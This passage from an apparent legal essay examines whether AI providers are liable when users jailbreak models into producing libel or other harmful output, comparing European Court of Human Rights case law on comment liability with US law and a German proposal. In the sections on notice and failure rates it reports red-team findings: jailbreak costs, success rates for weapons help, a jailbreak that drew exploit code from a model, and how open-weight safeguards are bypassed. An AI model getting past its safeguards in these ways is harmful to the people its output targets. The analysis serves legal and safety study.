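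The Court doubted that suing the people who wrote the comments was a realistic alternative for L., because Estonian attempts to trace anonymous commenters had produced mixed results and Delfi had no system for helping victims identify them. It saw nothing disproportionate in shifting the risk to a media company, which usually has more money than the author of a libel. The consequences for Delfi were also mild. It paid €320, plaintiffs in later Estonian cases won no damages for distress, and Delfi remained the country's most popular site for comments.

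The Court thought that notice and takedown, the system in which a website deletes unlawful material once somebody reports it, could work well in many cases. But it held that where comments consist of hate speech and direct threats, a state may make a news website liable for failing to remove them without delay, "even without notice from the alleged victim or from third parties". It confined the ruling to large commercial news sites, excluding discussion forums and those social media platforms that offer no content of their own.

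Estonia's Supreme Court wrote that Delfi should have prevented the comments from appearing, and also that it should have removed them. The Grand Chamber assumed that prompt removal would have been enough. Four judges in the majority wrote separately that this assumption was decisive. They thought that holding a website liable for failing to prevent comments could breach Article 10, because the site would have to check each comment before publication. In their view, a state may hold a website liable if the site "knew, or ought to have known" of clearly unlawful comments. They thought that failing to notice such comments for six weeks came close to wilful ignorance.

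Judges Sajó and Tsotsoria objected in their dissent that the majority had approved a rule of constructive knowledge. They argued that a company which must delete unreported comments at once has to supervise its site day and night, and that this is strict liability in practice. In their view, a company that has to pay for strangers' words will delete lawful comments to be safe, or close the comment section. They called this "collateral censorship", a term they took from the law professor Jack Balkin.

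The dissenters also thought it wrong to treat Delfi as a publisher. A newspaper editor can read an article before printing it and typically employs the journalist. Delfi approved nothing in advance and in most cases did not know who its commenters were. "Control presupposes knowledge", the dissenters wrote, and they pointed out that the overwhelming majority of European states required actual knowledge for liability. They faulted the Court's majority for condemning Delfi's filter without hearing an expert or asking what a good filter could have done in 2006.

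The criticism about the filter is convincing, and it applies equally to a safeguard that a jailbreak defeats. The prediction about comment sections has less support, at least for Delfi, where the number of comments kept growing, though a small website with no money for moderators might well have closed its comment section.

### Milder comments and smaller websites

The Court reached the opposite result in *Magyar Tartalomszolgáltatók Egyesülete and Index.hu Zrt v. Hungary*, decided in February 2016, which Voorhoof (2016) describes as the first test of the *Delfi* principles. Anonymous users had posted vulgar comments about a real estate website's business practices on Index.hu, a Hungarian news site, and on the site of MTE, a self-regulatory body for internet content providers. According to the judgment, Hungary's supreme court refused to treat either as an intermediary and held both liable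 for allowing the comments to appear. Hungary's Constitutional Court upheld that result, reasoning that if liability rests on the fact of publication, it makes no difference whether a website moderates comments.

The Court unanimously found a breach of Article 10, according to its press release, *A self-regulatory body and an Internet news portal were not liable* (2016). McCully (2016), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, explains that the Court distinguished *Delfi* because that case had involved "clearly unlawful speech". The Hungarian comments were rude, but they contained no threats or hatred and damaged at most a company's commercial reputation. The Court thought notice and takedown could have protected the company well enough against comments of that kind.

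Some victims have complained that a state did too little to protect them. In *Pihl v. Sweden* (2017), an anonymous commenter on a small association's blog called Pihl a drug user. The association deleted the comment the day after he complained, and the Swedish courts rejected his claim for damages. The Court dismissed his complaint under Article 8. It took into account that the association was small and made no profit, so the comment was unlikely to reach many readers.

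*Tamiz v. the United Kingdom* (2017) concerned abusive comments on a blog that Google hosted. Google passed Tamiz's complaint to the blogger after some delay, and the blogger took the page down. The English courts stopped Tamiz's libel claim against Google because any damage before the page came down was trivial. The European Court accepted that a state may refuse to hear a claim that involves no real and substantial harm.

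In *Høiness v. Norway* (2019), anonymous users of a debate forum made sexual remarks about a lawyer. The forum's moderators deleted one remark on their own initiative and others soon after she complained. The Norwegian courts rejected her claim against the forum's owner, and the Court found no breach of Article 8. None of these three rulings required a state to reject the claim.

In *Jezior v. Poland* (2020), by contrast, the Court applied the four *Delfi* factors and found that the state had breached Article 10 by imposing liability. Jezior ran a blog about local politics while standing for the council, and an anonymous reader posted an offensive comment about the mayor. Jezior deleted it promptly, but the Polish courts held him liable anyway.

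In *Magyar Jeti v. Hungary* (2018), a Hungarian news site had linked to a YouTube interview in which a local Roma leader blamed the political party Jobbik for an incident at a school. The Hungarian courts held the site liable, regardless of fault, for spreading a false statement. The Court found a breach of Article 10. It said national courts should ask whether the journalist endorsed the statement, repeated it or only linked to it, whether the journalist knew or could reasonably have known that it was defamatory, and whether the journalist acted in good faith. The Hungarian courts had not considered knowledge or good faith because both are irrelevant under strict liability.

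### Sanchez v. France

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights returned to the subject in *Sanchez v. France* (2023). In October 2011 Julien Sanchez, a parliamentary candidate in Nîmes for the far-right Front National, used his public Facebook page to mock a rival. About fifteen comments followed. A supporter, S.B., wrote that the rival had turned Nîmes into Algiers, and added a jibe at "Leilla" (the rival's partner was called Leila T.). Another supporter, L.R., who worked on Sanchez's campaign, wrote that Muslims ran the drug trade in one of the city's streets.

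Leila T. saw the comments the next morning and went straight to S.B.'s hairdressing salon to confront him. He deleted his comment just after she left and told Sanchez about the argument later that day. Two days afterwards Sanchez asked his contributors to be careful what they wrote, but deleted nothing. L.R.'s comments were still there on 6 December.

A French court convicted all three men of inciting hatred or violence. It convicted Sanchez as the "producer" of the page, under a 1982 statute on audiovisual communication. French courts had interpreted the statute to make a producer guilty if he fails to delete unlawful comments promptly once he knows about them. An appeal court reduced his fine from €4,000 to €3,000. He also had to pay Leila T. €1,000 in damages, jointly with S.B., and €1,000 towards her costs.

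The Grand Chamber found no breach of Article 10, by thirteen votes to four. It held that the comments, which appeared during an election campaign and at a time of local tension, amounted to hate speech. It then applied the *Delfi* factors, although it had excluded social media pages from the scope of *Delfi*. Sanchez was a politician who had run his party's internet strategy for seven years, and he told investigators that he looked at the page every day. He also said that his 1,800 Facebook friends wrote too much for him to read, but this did not persuade the judges because the post had attracted only about fifteen comments.

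The Court favoured "a sharing of liability between all the actors involved", with the degree depending on each one's situation. A little-known private person has the fewest duties, a local candidate has more, and a national politician has more still, because of their greater influence and resources for moderation. The Court said that professional companies that create social networks also "necessarily have certain obligations".

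The Court wrote that some moderation after publication, or automatic filtering, "would be desirable" so that clearly unlawful comments disappear within a reasonable time, even if no injured person has complained. It said this about the host, Facebook, as well as the account holder. The facts did not require the Court to go this far, because S.B. had alerted Sanchez to the trouble. A government that wanted to require filtering could cite the passage, but calling something desirable does not make it a duty under the Convention. The Court also acknowledged that no rule in force at the time required filtering and that Facebook gave Sanchez no practical way to check comments before they appeared.

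The weakest part of the judgment concerns S.B.'s comment, the only one that mentioned Leila T. The Court agreed that it would be excessive to expect Sanchez to delete the comment before S.B. did. Yet it upheld the order that he pay Leila T., because L.R. had taken up S.B.'s remarks before S.B. deleted them and, in the Court's view, the comments together formed an "ongoing dialogue". Judge Ravarani, who dissented on this point, called the reasoning "intellectual acrobatics" and noted that S.B. and L.R. had not been replying to each other.

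The other three dissenters thought Sanchez could not have foreseen his conviction from the French statute and case law. Judges Wojtyczek and Zünd added that a fair system would at least give an account holder notice and a reasonable time to delete comments before holding him personally liable. Their objection is stronger for a criminal conviction than for a civil award like the one against Delfi.

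### Can anyone predict the result?

Martin Husovec, a scholar of internet law, and several co-authors argue that the test has become unpredictable. Some of the Court's judges have expressed similar worries. Four judges who wrote separately in *Delfi* complained that the majority had relied on "case-specific reasoning" and left the principles for later. Judge Kūris voted with the majority in *Sanchez* after "strong hesitations", and was not sure he would do so again on different facts. The four factors have no fixed weight, and the Court has never said how many must favour a website for it to win.

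The factors can also conflict. A company that hides its users' identities makes them harder to sue, which counts against it, but the Court recognised in *Delfi* that anonymity protects people from reprisals and helps ideas to circulate. A company that checks every comment takes better measures, but also shows that it controls them.

In the Court's defence, it reviews decisions made under dozens of legal systems, and a precise rule for websites would take away the choice that the Convention leaves to national legislatures. Gosztonyi (2019) credits the Court with a significant contribution to the proposals for digital regulation then due in 2020, so legislators have apparently been able to use its case law.

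The Court's results are also more consistent than its reasoning, and a lawyer could give useful advice based on them. In both Grand Chamber cases where the Court approved liability, the comments amounted to hate speech and some stayed online for about six weeks. When the words were merely insulting, or the defendant removed them promptly, the Court usually either found against liability or accepted a state's refusal to impose it.

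*Zöchling v. Austria* (2023) complicates the pattern. A news website had deleted a hateful comment about a journalist after she complained, and the Austrian courts rejected her claim for that reason. The Court found a breach of Article 8 because the Austrian courts had not properly weighed her rights against those of the website. A state that chooses notice and takedown may therefore have to let its courts consider more than how quickly a website responded. Outcomes remain hard to predict in intermediate cases, such as when a small company removes hate speech after a week.

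### Google v. Russia

Most of these cases began with an injured person, but in *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), the state itself wanted to control what appeared online. Russia fined Google for not removing YouTube videos that supported an imprisoned opposition politician or reported independently on the invasion of Ukraine. The fines depended partly on Google's revenue and came to billions of roubles.

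Russian courts also ordered Google to restore the account of Tsargrad, a television channel whose owner was under sanctions. They set a penalty of 100,000 roubles a day that doubled every week. Other channels brought similar claims, and Google calculated that the penalties passed 16 trillion US dollars in total. Tsargrad had earned 24,400 roubles a day, less than €300, from advertising on YouTube.

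The Court found that Russia had breached Article 10 both by punishing Google for keeping the videos up and by forcing it to carry Tsargrad. The result was hardly in doubt, since Russia had left the Convention system in September 2022 and did not defend the case. The Court could still judge events before that date. It lists 8 October 2025 as the date the judgment became final.

The reasoning matters more than the result for companies that run AI models. The Court held that Google has its own right to decide what content it is prepared to host, even though it does so for profit. McGonagle places the judgment in an emerging line of cases on platforms' freedom of expression. An AI company could make the same argument if a government ordered it to remove its model's refusals.

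The Court also said that companies which manage or curate content, including by algorithm, have duties of care and due diligence, which may grow with the size of the audience. It relied partly on a 2018 recommendation by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers that discussed intermediaries that "produce or manage content". In the United States, TikTok lost its Section 230 defence in *Anderson* because it had chosen which videos to show. The European Court gives companies no fixed immunity to lose, and treats a more active role as one of the facts it weighs.

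### Is a model's output anyone's expression?

The Court had not ruled on generative AI by March 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026). Officials prepared that version for the Committee of Ministers after the steering committee on media adopted the text in December as the *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The guidance does not bind the Court. The lack of a precedent would not stop the Court from applying Article 10 to a chatbot, because it treats the Convention as a "living instrument" and interprets it in light of present-day conditions.

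Article 10 gives rights to "everyone", and the Court has held that this includes companies. A model is neither a human being nor a company. If Article 10 protects its output, the right must belong to somebody else, such as the user who wrote the prompt, the provider, or the people who want to read the output.

The user has a good claim to protection when the model only helps express something the user already meant, for example by correcting the grammar of a speech. The Council of Europe says that whether AI-assisted expression in general deserves the same protection as human expression is "still debated". It suggests four criteria: how far a person directed the process, what design choices the companies involved made and why, what human expression the output conveys, and how closely the output matches what the user intended.

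The user who jailbreaks a model to get a story about a woman's fraud directed the process and received what he wanted. On those two criteria, the story unexpectedly looks like his expression, even though the model invented the bank and the missing money. Under Section 230, the same invented details would count heavily against the provider. If a model makes up the accusation in reply to an innocent question, nobody intended it, and the user has little claim to it as expression. The criterion about design choices is harder to apply to the jailbreak, because the provider built the system that wrote the story but also trained it to refuse.

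However, the criteria concern protection, and deciding that the story is the user's expression would not settle who is liable for it. Delfi was held liable for comments that its readers wrote.

*Delfi* also suggests that the Court could decide a case about a model without first deciding whose expression the output is. The Court held that most of the comments were hate speech or incitement to violence, which Article 10 does not protect, so the commenters' freedom of expression was not at issue. It then considered whether the award had breached Delfi's own freedom to impart information. If a national court made a provider pay damages for a libel that a user obtained by jailbreaking its model, the provider could similarly argue that the award restricted its freedom to offer a service through which people receive and impart ideas.

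The comparison is imperfect because Delfi gave human authors a place to publish, whereas a model produces the words itself. A government could argue that a provider is closer to a newspaper that prints its own articles, and the words "produce or manage" in the 2018 recommendation would support a stricter approach to companies that produce content. But even a newspaper has Article 10 rights, so the state would still have to justify the award.

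Safeguards can also restrict expression. The Council of Europe recognises that filters on a model can amount to content moderation, and warns that badly designed ones can in the worst case become censorship. It sees a particular danger when filtering is automatic, no human oversees it, and the system can't recognise satire or parody. It also accepts that neglected moderation can help hate speech spread. A state that wants stronger safeguards therefore has to consider what lawful material users would lose.

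That would make a rule of automatic liability for every jailbroken output hard to defend. Estonia could justify its €320 award by pointing to obvious threats that Delfi had overlooked for six weeks. A provider whose safeguards were already as good as it could make them would have no comparable failure to correct, and could reduce its liability further only by refusing lawful requests.

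## What do notice, control and knowledge mean when the content comes from a model?

When someone sues a company over other people's words, American and European courts consider similar facts but draw different conclusions from them, as the table shows. These facts are whether the victim complained, how much control the company had over the content, and what it knew. One of the American cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), concerned how much a company must know before a court can treat it as helping its users do wrong. The Court did not decide the case under Section 230.

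| | United States | European Court of Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Where Section 230 applies, a complaint does not make a service liable (*Zeran*), though breaking a promise to the victim can (*Barnes*). | States may spare a website that promptly deletes insults (*Pihl*) and sometimes must (*Jezior*). They may require faster action against hate speech and threats, even if nobody complains (*Delfi*). |
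| Control | A service can screen users' content and keep its defence, but loses it by helping to make the content unlawful (*Roommates.com*). | The power to delete comments counts towards liability (*Delfi*). Duties grow with influence and resources (*Sanchez*). |
| Knowledge | Section 230 protects even a service that knows of the content (*Zeran*). Knowing in general that wrongdoers use a service is not enough for aiding and abetting (*Taamneh*). | A state may impose liability for clearly unlawful comments that a large news site failed to notice (*Delfi*). In a case about a link, the Court said national judges should consider knowledge and good faith (*Magyar Jeti*). |

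In most of these cases, a stranger wrote the words and they stayed in public view until somebody deleted them, whereas the provider's own software generates a chatbot's answer, which usually appears on one user's screen.

### Notice when there is nothing to take down

A website can act on notice by deleting a comment. Suppose again that a user jailbreaks a model into writing a story that a named woman committed fraud. She may never hear of it unless he shows it to someone. If he posts it on a social network, only he or the platform can remove the copy that harms her. The provider has at most a record of the conversation. Deleting that record would not help her reputation and could hurt her, because it may be her best evidence against the user.

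The provider could do more for her by keeping the record, closing the user's account and, if a court orders it, telling her who he is. But she will mainly want the model to stop producing the accusation. The steps this requires depend on how broad her complaint is.

A complaint about a single output is easy to check but achieves little, because even if the provider blocks the exact wording, the model can make the same accusation in different words to the next user. English judges faced this problem with search engines, in a line of cases that *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) applies to language models. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), Google's automatic summaries of search results attached words like "scam" to a company's services. Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not a publisher, even after the company complained. He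 reasoned that Google could block a particular web address but could not "press a button to ensure the offending words never appear again".

Binns and Edwards think OpenAI would have the same trouble, but they doubt that the precedent is still good law. The Court of Appeal later held, in *Tamiz v Google*, that Google could become the publisher of a blog it hosted once it had notice. An Australian court rejected Eady's approach because search engines "operate precisely as intended by those who own them". Eady's point about the button is a reason not to require a guarantee that the words will never come back, but the law can still require an effort to prevent their return.

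The woman might instead ask the provider to stop all accusations of fraud against her. The simplest response is a filter on her name. Binns and Edwards expect such filters to fail sometimes, and a filter can also affect other people with the same name. They mention Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert to whom a chatbot attributed the acts of a convicted terrorist with the same name. A filter that suppressed any link between that name and terrorism would protect the expert but also block accurate statements about the terrorist. A filter on the woman's name would similarly block accurate reports if prosecutors later charged her.

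A report may also concern a whole class of jailbreaks, and a recent case shows how a provider can respond. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The technique led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Users regained access to the model on 1 July.

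The episode suggests that a provider under heavy pressure can deal with one known technique in less than three weeks. The new filter also affects lawful users, because it flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic maintains that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which weaker models could do equally well. A lesser complaint from a private individual would not normally get this much attention.

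Anthropic has since drafted a scale for grading such reports from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says researchers can submit jailbreaks through a dedicated programme. A dated, graded report would make it hard for a provider to deny later that it knew of the technique. But the scale covers only cybersecurity, so a jailbreak useful only for libelling private people would score nothing. These reports also usually come from researchers and name no victim, whereas the complaints in *Zeran* and *Delfi* came from or on behalf of the person harmed.

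### Control before the answer and after release

Delfi had little influence over what a reader wrote, but it could delete the comment afterwards. A model provider has more influence over an answer before the user sees it, because it chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse, filters prompts and answers, and decides who may have an account. But it cannot recall the answer once it is on the user's screen.

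This matters for the four concurring judges' objection in *Delfi* to making a site check comments before publication. Some AI providers already make such checks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists, among other safeguards, filters on answers and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it responds. A government could therefore argue that requiring such checks is nothing unusual. The provider would have a good reply in a libel case, because a filter can recognize instructions for a weapon from the text alone but cannot tell that way whether a particular woman committed fraud.

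Providers also argue that nobody can foresee what a model will generate. Binns and Edwards call the general form of this argument the "automation fallacy". They argue that algorithms behave as they do because companies program and tune them, often for profit. Both positions contain some truth. A provider can make false accusations rarer across millions of conversations, but it cannot predict which conversation will contain the next one. It controls the rate of harmful outputs, while courts have mostly dealt with companies that controlled particular items.

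A company's control over that rate seems to depend largely on how hard it tries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack. The scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The Institute concluded that safeguards are strong mainly where a company has put effort and money into building and testing them. That makes it harder for a provider to treat jailbreaks as outside its control.

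A company gives up most of this control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. The company has no account to close and no record of the conversation. It cannot fix a weakness in copies that other people hold, and those people can switch off any separate monitoring. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop a working attack on software. CAISI added that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards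 resist prompts.

A complaint to Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, would achieve nothing if the libel came from a copy on someone's own computer. The company's last real opportunity to prevent harm was before release. For example, it could have removed some material from the training data, a method for which the UK AI Security Institute reports early but uncertain evidence. If a company's duties depend only on what it could do after a complaint, a developer can reduce them by giving up control of its model.

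### How often safeguards fail

Government evaluators and independent testers have published several measurements since 2025, not all of the same thing. In September 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When a common jailbreaking technique was used, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

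The UK AI Security Institute measured how much effort its experts needed to find "universal" jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. They needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. They tested more than 30 systems, the latest released in October 2025, and found weaknesses in every one.

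In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, put the same idea in dollar terms. It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. A jailbreak covering every field tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It warns that a skilled attacker would do better than its automated one.

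More recent models still fail occasionally. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, Gemini 4 Neon's rate was 6.2%. These rates are low, but attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the chemical weapons rates would give an attacker a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the OpenAI model and about 12 on Google's. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider that monitors its accounts may well intervene before the fiftieth attempt.

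These figures mostly concern weapons and hacking, where companies have reason to build their strongest defences, and none of them measures false accusations or sexual images. Davies, of the UK institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that testers needed five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Getting a model to libel a neighbour is therefore probably easier than the figures on weapons suggest.

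A provider with many users can foresee with practical certainty that some of them will defeat its safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. But nobody can predict from a failure rate who will succeed, whom the output will harm, or what it will contain. The strongest evidence against a provider is therefore that it left a specific, known weakness open. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defence already exists. A provider could have discovered such a weakness by trying published attacks.

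### General knowledge and particular knowledge

*Taamneh* is the leading American case on the difference between knowing that abuse happens and knowing about a particular wrong. In 2017 a man acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people in an Istanbul nightclub. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute on aiding and abetting international terrorism. Anyone who aids and abets such an act "by knowingly providing substantial assistance" is liable to its victims. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their services to recruit and raise money, had profited from advertisements beside ISIS material, and had done too little to remove that material.

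The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It interpreted aiding and abetting to require conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in the wrong. Under this test, a plaintiff who shows little knowledge must show more assistance, and vice versa. The family had shown that the companies knew they played some part in ISIS's activities, but not that they gave ISIS special treatment or had any close connection with the attack. The family complained mostly of a failure to act, and identified no duty to cut off customers found to be using a service for illicit ends. According to the official summary of the decision, the family's theory would make a communications company liable for almost any wrong if it knew the wrongdoers were its customers and did nothing.

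A provider will compare this with its own general awareness of jailbreaks, and the comparison is strong if the plaintiff relies only on that awareness. xAI's reports to the American child protection centre prove that it knew about abuse of Grok, but they do not show that it knowingly helped any particular user.

The comparison is weaker on assistance. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed that the platforms mostly transmitted what other people had uploaded, and its summary likened creating them to creating email or mobile phones. A model gives more help because it writes the libel or draws the picture itself. Since more assistance can compensate for less knowledge, a court might require less knowledge to hold an AI company liable. The model's output is also more closely connected to the harm. ISIS's posts were remote from the nightclub attack, while a false accusation is itself the wrong that the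 victim complains of. A company that had trained its model to refuse would still have a good argument, because it had tried to prevent the user from succeeding.

*Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* (2023) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the Court's opinion in *Taamneh* but called it "narrow in important respects". She thought other allegations might lead to different results. *Taamneh* also concerns only liability for helping someone else do wrong. A victim who sues a provider for its own libel or carelessness does not have to prove that the provider joined in the user's wrongdoing.

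Constructive knowledge raises a further problem because AI companies document their models' faults extensively. Henderson and colleagues describe red-teaming as widespread and ask whether the faults it uncovers expose companies to liability. They think many do not, since a harmful answer in a test need not lead to real-world liability. Companies also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. Anthropic disclosed in the card for its 5.1 models that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors.

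A sentence like that shows that the company knew of a risk. It does not show that the company had reason to know of a story about a particular woman, any more than a bookseller who knows that some books are libellous has reason to know which ones. A red-team report is stronger evidence of knowledge if it describes the technique the user later used and the company did nothing about it. Even then, the company has learned of a weakness and not of a victim, so the report is better evidence of carelessness than of knowledge that a given statement is unlawful. Treating every such report as knowledge of later outputs would also give companies a reason to test less.

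Records of a single account, such as the repeated refusals xAI alleges in Harwood's case, can reveal more. If a company's monitoring flags an account after many refusals in a row, its staff have reason to check what the model produced when the refusals stopped. Even if nobody read the alert, it might meet the constructive-knowledge test that the four concurring judges proposed in *Delfi*. American courts applying *Zeran* would not consider constructive knowledge as long as Section 230 covered the output.

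### Feng's proposal for German law

European law has a gap on liability for AI outputs. Binns and Edwards report a consensus among scholars that the EU's hosting exemption does not fit language models, because it covers content that a user provides, and someone who asks for information has hardly provided the answer. In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, Feng explains that the EU's revised product liability rules do not help a libelled person either, because they cover death, injury and damage to property or data, but not reputation or copyright. Feng, a doctoral candidate in Munich, proposes that German courts fill the gap with general tort law.

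The proposal's premise is that the AI system, not its provider, actively generates an unlawful output. The provider should therefore be liable only for negligently failing to prevent harm. German law imposes duties of care on people who control a source of danger, but requires only reasonable effort. Under the proposal, a provider's most important duties begin when it learns of a specific infringement.

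Feng takes the main precedent from a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's search autocomplete, which had linked a company with Scientology. The court regarded Google as directly responsible for suggestions that its software produced, but generally required it to act only after a complaint, and then to prevent such violations in future. A regional court in Kiel was much stricter. It held a business information portal liable for false statements that its automated system had produced about a company, whether or not the portal knew of them. The decision was still open to appeal when Feng criticised it for pushing companies towards checking every output.

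"Knowledge" in this scheme includes what a company ought to have discovered, but only where the illegality is clearly apparent. General awareness is not enough, and Feng relies on the EU's Court of Justice, which held that a platform does not lose the hosting exemption merely because it knows that some users share infringing material. The distinction resembles the one in *Taamneh*, although the two courts were interpreting very different laws. The knowledge must also belong to human beings, since Feng doubts that a model can judge whether something is illegal. A provider should not count as knowing about outputs merely because it voluntarily monitors them.

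Complaints would normally come from victims and, for public chatbots, also from trusted organisations that specialise in reporting unlawful content. Because a complaint is only an allegation, the provider may have to investigate. If the complaint is justified, the provider must stop the output from appearing again. Its filters should also catch substantially similar content, as the Court of Justice allowed for social network posts in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019). To protect lawful expression, the filters should block only manifest violations, with human review where necessary.

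Feng would demand more from services with a heightened risk of infringement. The example is a Chinese copyright case about a platform where users could train and share small add-on models. One add-on made the platform's image generator reliably draw Ultraman, a Japanese character. The Hangzhou court thought the platform might be liable even without notice, because the add-on made the results easier to predict and other users could keep reusing it. But Feng would exempt developers that only supply businesses or publish open weights, even after a victim has notified them.

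The proposal gives victims a practical remedy without making providers guarantee every sentence a model produces. Its most doubtful premise is that the provider generates nothing, but a German court could reject that premise and keep the rest. The autocomplete ruling supports this, since it treated Google as directly responsible for its software's suggestions and still required a complaint before Google became liable.

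The requirement of a specific infringement causes more trouble for jailbreaks. Suppose a researcher shows a provider that a certain technique reliably turns ordinary photographs into sexual images. The report names no victim, so it seems to give the provider only general awareness, and the provider could wait to act. The first woman whose picture someone uploads would then have no claim against the provider, although it knew exactly how the harm would happen. Feng's stricter duty would cover an app designed to undress people in photographs, but probably not a general chatbot with the same weakness. It would make more sense for a credible report of a technique to trigger a duty to investigate it.

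Filtering is the other weak point. Feng concedes that a filter that compares outputs with existing text cannot detect false statements of fact, and that users can easily get around it. Extending the filter to similar content helps when the original is a copyrighted picture, but an accusation of fraud can be worded in many ways. A filter broad enough to catch every version will also catch some true statements about the same person.

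The exemption for open weights follows from the principle, which Feng endorses, that the law should not require the impossible. The exemption makes sense for complaints that arrive after release. But it also means the proposal does not require the developer to add output filters, on the assumption that a downstream business will add them. When a private person runs the model at home, there is no such business. Feng points out that Microsoft and Google promise to cover some of their business customers' losses, but those promises protect the customers and give the victim no claim of her own.

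### The same accusation a week later

Suppose the woman discovers that someone has posted the fraud story. She sends the provider a screenshot and documents showing that the bank in the story has never dealt with her. A week later, a different user jailbreaks the same model and gets the same accusation.

In the United States, the result depends first on where the accusation came from. If the first user wrote it and the model only improved the prose, Section 230 probably protects the provider, and her complaint makes no difference under *Zeran*. If the model invented the details, the defence probably fails for the first output, but the second may need a separate answer. If the second user copied the accusation from the first user's post and asked the model to rewrite it, the provider would have a better Section 230 defence for the second output than for the first, even though it had received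 her complaint in between.

If Section 230 does not apply, the complaint matters because American libel law usually requires fault. In a claim over the first output, she can say only that the provider knew jailbreaks happen, but in a claim over the second she can prove that it knew of this accusation and had evidence that it was false. If she instead accuses the provider of aiding the second user, she still has to overcome *Taamneh*, because the provider knew about the accusation but had never heard of him, and leaving a letter unanswered is closer to inaction than to participation. A specific promise to her that the model would not repeat the story could support a separate claim, as Yahoo's promise did in *Barnes*.

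In Europe a national court would decide first, and the European Court of Human Rights would review the result if one side complained. An award for the first output would go further than *Delfi*, because a fraud story, unlike the threats in that case, can look plausible until someone checks it. The provider could also cite the Court's view in *Index.hu* that notice and takedown can protect people well enough against milder comments. A government would answer that the provider's own model wrote this story.

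An award for the second output would be easier to defend, especially if the provider had ignored her. A national court that refused to consider what the provider had tried to do would risk the criticism the Court made of Hungary in *Magyar Jeti*. If a national court instead rejected her claim without weighing the harm to her, just because the provider had replied quickly, she could rely on *Zöchling*.

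Under Feng's rule, the provider would normally not be liable to her for the first output. Once she complained, it would have to examine the documents and, if satisfied that the story was false, take reasonable steps to prevent a repeat. Closing the first user's account would not be enough, because everyone else could still obtain the story. If the provider had added a sensible filter and the second user got past it, she would probably lose. The Kiel court's approach would make the provider liable both times.

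She would also have to show that the second output harmed her. If the second user never showed the story to anyone, the damage might be too slight to justify a case, as it was in *Tamiz*.

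## Is the provider the speaker of what its model was made to say?

The two main American rulings on false statements by chatbots do not settle whether the provider is the speaker. In one, OpenAI won because the reader had not believed the statement and the company was not at fault. In the other, a judge decided only that a lawsuit against Google could continue. German courts have gone further and treated statements by Google's and xAI's models as the companies' own. Nobody in these cases proved that a user had jailbroken the model, so a provider can still argue that a libel obtained that way should be treated differently.

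### What an American claimant must prove

Even if Section 230 does not protect the provider whose model invented the story of a woman's fraud, she still has to win a libel case. State laws differ, but she will generally need to show a false statement of fact about her, publication, fault and damage. Publication means only that at least one other person received the statement. Delaware does not require proof of financial loss for some kinds of accusation. Tennessee requires evidence of harm, though humiliation or emotional distress can be enough, as Judge Adams (2026) explains in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

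The requirement of fault comes from the First Amendment. Libel was traditionally close to strict liability, so a newspaper that printed a damaging falsehood had to pay even if the mistake was honest. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official had won damages over a civil rights advertisement that got some details wrong. The Supreme Court reversed the award because it wanted public debate to be "uninhibited, robust, and wide open", as Justice William Brennan put it (quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review). A publisher that may have to pay for any honest error will also leave out true statements that it can't prove.

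A public figure must therefore prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. The term means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. When the defendant is a company, the evidence must also concern the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication. This requirement is hard to apply to a chatbot, because no employee reads an answer before the user does.

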